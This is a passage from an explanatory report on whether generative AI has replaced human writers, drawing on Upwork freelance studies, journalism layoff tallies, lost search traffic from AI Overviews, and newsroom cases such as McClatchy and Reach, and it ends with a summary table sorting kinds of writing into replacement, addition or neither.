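Replacement is easier to detect in freelance work, because a client who pays for one blog post at a time can stop at any moment. Xiang Hui, Oren Reshef and Luofeng Zhou studied Upwork, a website where clients advertise work to freelancers. They found that freelancers in the occupations most exposed to AI had 2% fewer contracts and earned 5% less, according to Brookings' *Is generative AI a job killer?*. The decline began within months of ChatGPT's release in November 2022. The sample included 92,547 freelancers, according to TheWrap's *Study Finds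 ChatGPT Drives Down Freelance Work, Pay*. The most experienced freelancers lost more than others.

Demirci and colleagues found a much larger effect, a 30% fall in advertisements for writing jobs relative to jobs that depend on manual skills, according to The Decoder's *Generative AI reduces demand for some freelance jobs*. This figure counts the jobs on offer, while the smaller one counts the work each freelancer gets. If writers leave a shrinking market, the work per remaining writer falls less than the total. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) describes another early study, by Liu and colleagues, in which the numbers of jobs and active freelancers in writing and translation both fell, but jobs fell faster.

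Some kinds of writing work lost more than others. A study of more than three million job posts found falling demand for translation and copywriting, according to the University of Copenhagen's *AI creates new winners and losers in the labour market*. *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (2025), which summarizes the same research, notes that demand fell most for short jobs. This fits the idea that clients first stopped paying for small tasks they could do themselves with a chatbot.

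The newest figures show the decline continuing. Chin, Kala and colleagues (2026), in *The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age*, compared Upwork's job posts with a sample of ChatGPT conversations. All six researchers work for OpenAI or Upwork, which both have an interest in the results. Content writing made up 14.5% of the conversations but only 1.27% of job posts in the first half of 2026. Its share of posts had fallen by 0.57 percentage points, or nearly a third, in a year. Requests for AI-generated written content also lost share among AI-related posts between 2023 and 2025, which suggests that clients weren't simply hiring people to run the models for them.

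*Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026) warns that falling demand for work exposed to AI may reflect a general economic contraction. Job posts on Upwork did fall overall between early 2023 and early 2025, but content-writing posts fell more than twice as fast, so the general fall can account for less than half of the decline in writing posts. Over roughly the same period, video and animation grew by about a third relative to the whole marketplace, and a slump alone would be unlikely to cause such a large difference between writing and video.

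Lost search traffic is harder to rule out as a cause. Companies commission many blog posts to attract visitors from Google, and have less reason to do so if those visitors stop coming. AI Overviews, the generated answers above Google's search results, may have caused some of the recent losses, but not those of 2022 and 2023, because Google didn't launch them until May 2024.

The evidence for replacement is weaker in translation. The Financial Express' *How artificial intelligence is dismantling the freelancer economy's lower rungs* cites an analysis of 2.2 million Upwork posts in which translation jobs fell by 20%. IT and networking jobs fell by 27%, so a drop of that size doesn't by itself point to machine translation as the cause.

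Writers who kept getting work may have lost bargaining power. Siddiq and Zhang (2026), in *Human Capital, AI, and Labor Commoditization*, found that Upwork clients now care less about a freelancer's skills and experience, and more about price, in the kinds of work more exposed to AI. That would help explain why experienced freelancers suffered.

Writers can lose one kind of work without losing income. In records covering 312,143 freelancers, total contracts and earnings held steady after ChatGPT's release, but established freelancers applied for 51–62% fewer jobs, according to Knowledge at Wharton. Some of those who stopped bidding for copywriting jobs may have found other work.

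### Newsroom jobs and the loss of search traffic

Newspapers have been losing journalists since long before language models could write an article. *Measuring Organizational Influence on Digital News* (2026) counts the authors named on news outlets' articles. The total fell throughout the period studied, from 157,000 in March 2018 to 38,000 in September 2026. So a newsroom that is smaller in 2026 than in 2022 might well have shrunk even without AI.

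The pace of journalism layoffs doesn't follow the spread of generated text. Tobitt (2026), in *More than 3,000 journalism job cuts tracked in UK and US*, counted about 3,400 cuts in 2025, 11% fewer than in 2024. US news organisations announced 2,254 cuts in the first eleven months of 2025, half as many as in the same months of 2024, according to Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *Challenger Report* (2025).

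Employers gave varied reasons for the 2026 job cuts. The examples below come from *Journalism job cuts in 2026 tracked* (Tobitt, 2026), except the Telegraph's, which comes from *Telegraph cuts up to 100 jobs* (Brooker, 2026).

| Employer | Jobs cut or at risk | Reason given |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Future (magazines and websites) | More than 7 | Falling search traffic |
| Pink News | Up to 11 | Changes at Snapchat |
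| NPR | Up to 30 | Audience habits and the end of federal subsidies |
| GB News | Up to 90 | Automated workflows |
| The Telegraph | Up to 100 | Becoming a "global, AI-powered" business |
| Scripps (local television) | 268 | AI, automation and centralised roles |

The reasons companies give for job cuts are only a rough guide to AI's role. A company may mention AI to impress investors, or avoid mentioning it so as not to anger readers and staff. GB News lost £22 million in its most recent reported year, so it had reason to cut jobs even without AI. Scripps uses AI partly to link recorded segments in broadcasts that have no presenter, which replaces people but doesn't produce articles.

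AI can also put journalists out of work without writing anything for their employer. If Google's AI Overviews answer a question, fewer people click through to the newspaper, and it earns less from advertising. *Measuring Organizational Influence on Digital News* estimates that monthly visits from search fell from 2.8 billion in May 2024 to 1.6 billion in June 2026, a 43% drop. Tobitt (2026) reports in *Fresh redundancies at Future as tech brands hurt by AI Overviews* that the British audience of Tom's Guide, one of Future's technology sites, has fallen by 55% since before AI Overviews.

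Evidence from before AI Overviews helps separate the two effects. *Strategic Response of News Publishers to Generative AI* (Zhao and Berman, 2025) covers 30 large newspaper sites, mainly up to May 2024. Job advertisements for writers and editors did not fall faster than those for other staff, and their share of all the newspapers' job advertisements rose somewhat. The newspapers also didn't publish more text, so there was no sign of replacement or addition. But job advertisements don't measure how many people leave, and large newspapers were never the heaviest users of generated text.

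Job cuts can have a mix of causes, as at McClatchy, which laid off more than 90 journalists in September 2026. A person close to the decision told the New York Times that the cuts were not about AI. At a staff meeting in November, executives said that visitors had fallen by 39% and paying digital subscribers by 17% in a year (Keierleber, 2026, *After gutting newsrooms, McClatchy plans to rebuild itself around AI*). The executives also presented four new websites, on true crime, the coastal South, the outdoors and college sport, which carry AI-generated articles and sponsored content.

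McClatchy has moved money from a kind of journalism that needs reporters to subjects it can cover without them. No machine is writing the stories that the Miami Herald's former reporters would have written. Comparing human and generated articles within local news would not reveal this shift, because the generated text appears in a different genre from the lost work.

The British newspaper group Reach is cutting a net 160 editorial jobs, but its content chief, David Higgerson, told staff to put less emphasis on the number of stories and more on original journalism. Online subscriptions have made room for more court and investigative reporting, according to Tobitt (2026, *Reach online subs have 'opened door' to more court and investigative reporting*). If this continues, Reach will employ fewer journalists overall but more of them in the genres that machines seldom write.

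The newsroom workers clearly replaced so far have mostly been in supporting roles. An engineer interviewed for *Do We Care About Personalization and Explainability?* (2026) said that one news organisation built its own version of ChatGPT and then dismissed some proofreaders. Their job was to correct text, so the articles they used to check could still be written entirely by humans.

Comparing newspaper owners is a better way to test whether generated text replaces reporters than looking at layoff announcements. If it does, chains with a high share of articles flagged as AI-generated, such as Boone Newsmedia, should have lost reporters at a higher rate since 2022 than chains with a lower share, such as Hearst, that lost similar amounts of traffic and advertising. If both lost reporters at the same rate, the cause is probably falling revenue.

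### Replacement, addition or neither

| Kind of writing | What the evidence suggests | Main reason for doubt |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Freelance web and marketing copy | Replacement | Lower search traffic may explain some recent losses |
| Freelance translation | Probably some replacement | Other freelance work fell too |
| Practical ebooks | Addition | Little is known about what human authors earn |
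| Self-published novels | Addition, probably with dilution | Nobody has followed authors who never used AI |
| Company earnings reports | Mostly addition | The software also took over a few hundred human reports a quarter |
| Local and national reporting | Jobs lost, but mainly for other reasons | Stated reasons are unreliable |
| Investigative reporting | Neither | No direct measurements |
| Guest opinion pieces | Unclear | The model may save the guest's time or an aide's job |

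Product descriptions belong on more than one line of the table. On the shopping platform, generated descriptions mostly filled empty pages, so they added to what people had written. But Chin and colleagues suggest that some clients who used to hire freelancers to write product descriptions now draft them in ChatGPT, which replaces the freelancers' work.
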